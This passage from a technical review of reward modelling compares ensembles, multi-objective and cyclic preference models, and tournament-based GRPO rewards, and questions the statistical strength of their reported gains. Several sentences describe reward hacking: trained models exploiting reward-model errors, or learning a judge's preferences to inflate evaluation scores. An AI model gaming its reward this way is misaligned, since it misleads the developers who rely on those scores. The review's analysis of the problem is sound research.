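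Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce the exploitation of errors but don't eliminate it, because sometimes every member makes the same mistake. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Juries of similar language models also fail to protect against mistakes that all their members make.

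Another defence is to train one reward model on both comparisons and separate marks for several qualities, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They report that the marks make the overall reward harder to exploit on unfamiliar text, while the comparisons improve the model's scores for the separate qualities. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline.

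### Preference models that allow cycles

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested a general preference model. The model handled cyclic preferences well, while a Bradley–Terry reward model does no better than guessing on them. It also beat a Bradley–Terry model by up to 9.1% on RewardBench, and language models trained with it gained up to 8.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

The RewardBench result is weak evidence about cycles. The benchmark tests whether a model picks a chosen answer over a rejected one, and a single reward per answer could get every such pair right. The improvement must come from something else, such as the extra flexibility of giving each answer several numbers. To show that modelling cycles improves a chatbot, an experiment would need several answers per prompt, evidence that people's preferences among them form cycles, and, for comparison, a version of the model with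 the same flexibility but no cyclic part.

### Why better ratings may not improve a reward model

Many corrections in sports ratings account for luck in one player's record. In a reward model, similar answers share the network's parameters, so lucky and unlucky labels on them already tend to cancel out. The remaining errors are ones that thousands of pairs repeat, such as a preference for long answers, and more labels don't remove them.

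A prior doesn't remove these biases either. Suppose the reward is 2 × accuracy + 1 × length, and the prior shrinks both weights by half. Every difference in reward also halves, but the order of the answers stays the same, so best-of-N sampling picks the same answer. In reinforcement learning, halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling β.

Training a network also introduces a problem that ratings don't have. *When Distance Distracts* shows that the size of an update depends not only on how surprising the result was, as in Elo, but also on how far apart the network places the two texts:

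size of the update to the last layer = (1 − p) × distance between the texts

Here p is the predicted chance of the recorded result. A wrongly ranked pair with a p of 0.3 and a distance of 1 produces an update of 0.7, while a correctly ranked pair with a p of 0.8 and a distance of 5 produces an update of 1. The network learns more from the pair it already ranked correctly, and may fail to learn small differences between similar answers.

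Missing links between items can leave Bradley–Terry scores without a unique solution. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* argues that DPO inherits this problem, so several different language models can minimize its loss while only one has the right relation to the true reward. Training still produces a working model, so the developer may not notice that other models would have fit the data equally well.

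### Tournaments during training

Tournaments avoid the problem of generalizing by comparing the new answers directly. They fit a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the language model writes several answers to the same prompt. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. The reward enters as

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

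The arbitrary constant for each prompt cancels out, so it is enough to know how the answers compare with one another.

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that scoring each answer separately becomes useless as a model improves, because its answers all score between, say, 0.8 and 0.9, and the judge's noise is as large as the differences between them. They have an LLM judge compare pairs of answers in both orders, then convert the ranks into evenly spaced rewards from 1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst. The next table shows how five comparison formats performed with groups of eight answers, using an 8-billion-parameter model on travel planning. The last column is the average win rate against a fixed set of answers.

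| Format | Pairs compared per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 16.4% |
| Every answer against one reference answer | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Single elimination with seeding | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeding means first comparing every answer with a reference answer, so that the strongest answers don't meet in the first round. It appears to get nearly the full benefit with half the comparisons. But the test had 250 questions, so each win rate has a standard error of about three points, and the order of the last three formats could easily be luck. The improvement over the starting model is much too large to be luck.

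In the main comparison, the seeded tournament reached 41.8%, against 16.4% for GRPO with separate marks. The tournament's judge also received the model's reasoning and tool use, while the judge giving separate marks received only the final answer, so some of the gain may come from the extra information. *ArenaFlow* (2026) builds on the same tournament and passes the credit for a good rank back to parts of the answer.

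In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer comparison, in which the methods differed only in how they turned the judge's verdicts into rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports, using a group of eight reports for each question. In one tournament format, the judge compared two reports at a time, and in the other it picked two winners out of four. They ran each tournament between one and eight times per group and added up the points. The table gives the trained models' scores on a benchmark of research tasks after one and two passes through the training data.

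| Tournaments per group | Twos, first pass | Twos, second pass | Fours, first pass | Fours, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 50.2 | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 52.3 | 47.8 | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| 8 | 47.0 | 53.8 | 41.2 | 55.1 |

After the second pass, the best tournament scored more than four points higher than both comparing all pairs (50.6) and the best method using separate marks (50.7). But the scores show no pattern of improvement with more tournaments, which should make the rewards more reliable. Groups of four with eight tournaments did worst after the first pass and best after the second.

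The ten second-pass scores average 51.8, with a standard deviation of 3.1. If the settings were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would on average score 4.8 points above the mean. It scored 3.3 above, so chance alone could explain its lead, just as it could if a company tested ten equally good variants on Arena. On average, tournaments beat all-pairs comparison by only about one point. Ordinary GRPO with separate marks scored at most 41.2 after the second pass, so the evidence that comparisons beat separate marks is stronger than the evidence that one comparison format beats another.

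The same language model acted as judge in training and in the final evaluation. If the trained model had learned to exploit that judge's preferences, its score would have risen too. An independent judge or human readers would have to assess the reports to rule this out.

Ranks, like separate marks, can also exaggerate differences between reports. If eight reports are equally good, one still ranks first and another last, so ArenaRL's rewards spread from 0 to 1 even if the judge picks winners at random. Swiss tournaments in schools likewise spread out the scores of equally good essays. A Bradley–Terry fit with a prior would give reports of similar quality similar rewards, but developers would have to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation, because that division would stretch the rewards apart again.

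### Small models and few repeated runs

The language models and reward models in these experiments mostly have between 160 million and 8 billion parameters. Tests of the tie formulas for DPO used models of at most 7 billion, and Coste's tests of ensembles used a language model of 1.4 billion. Larger reward models may make fewer errors for training to exploit, but larger language models may also be better at finding those that remain. We therefore can't assume the results hold for larger models.

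Sun and colleagues ran five random seeds per setting, as did Kruzhilov. The main tables for the tournament methods and the graded labels give only one score per setting, which makes small gains hard to judge. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted different shares of their labels by one grade, the shifts did no clear harm, but RewardBench accuracy ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%. That range is wider than most leads in their main results.

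Repeating the runs would settle many of these questions, but it is expensive. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of three points, each method needs about nine runs to give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of four points.
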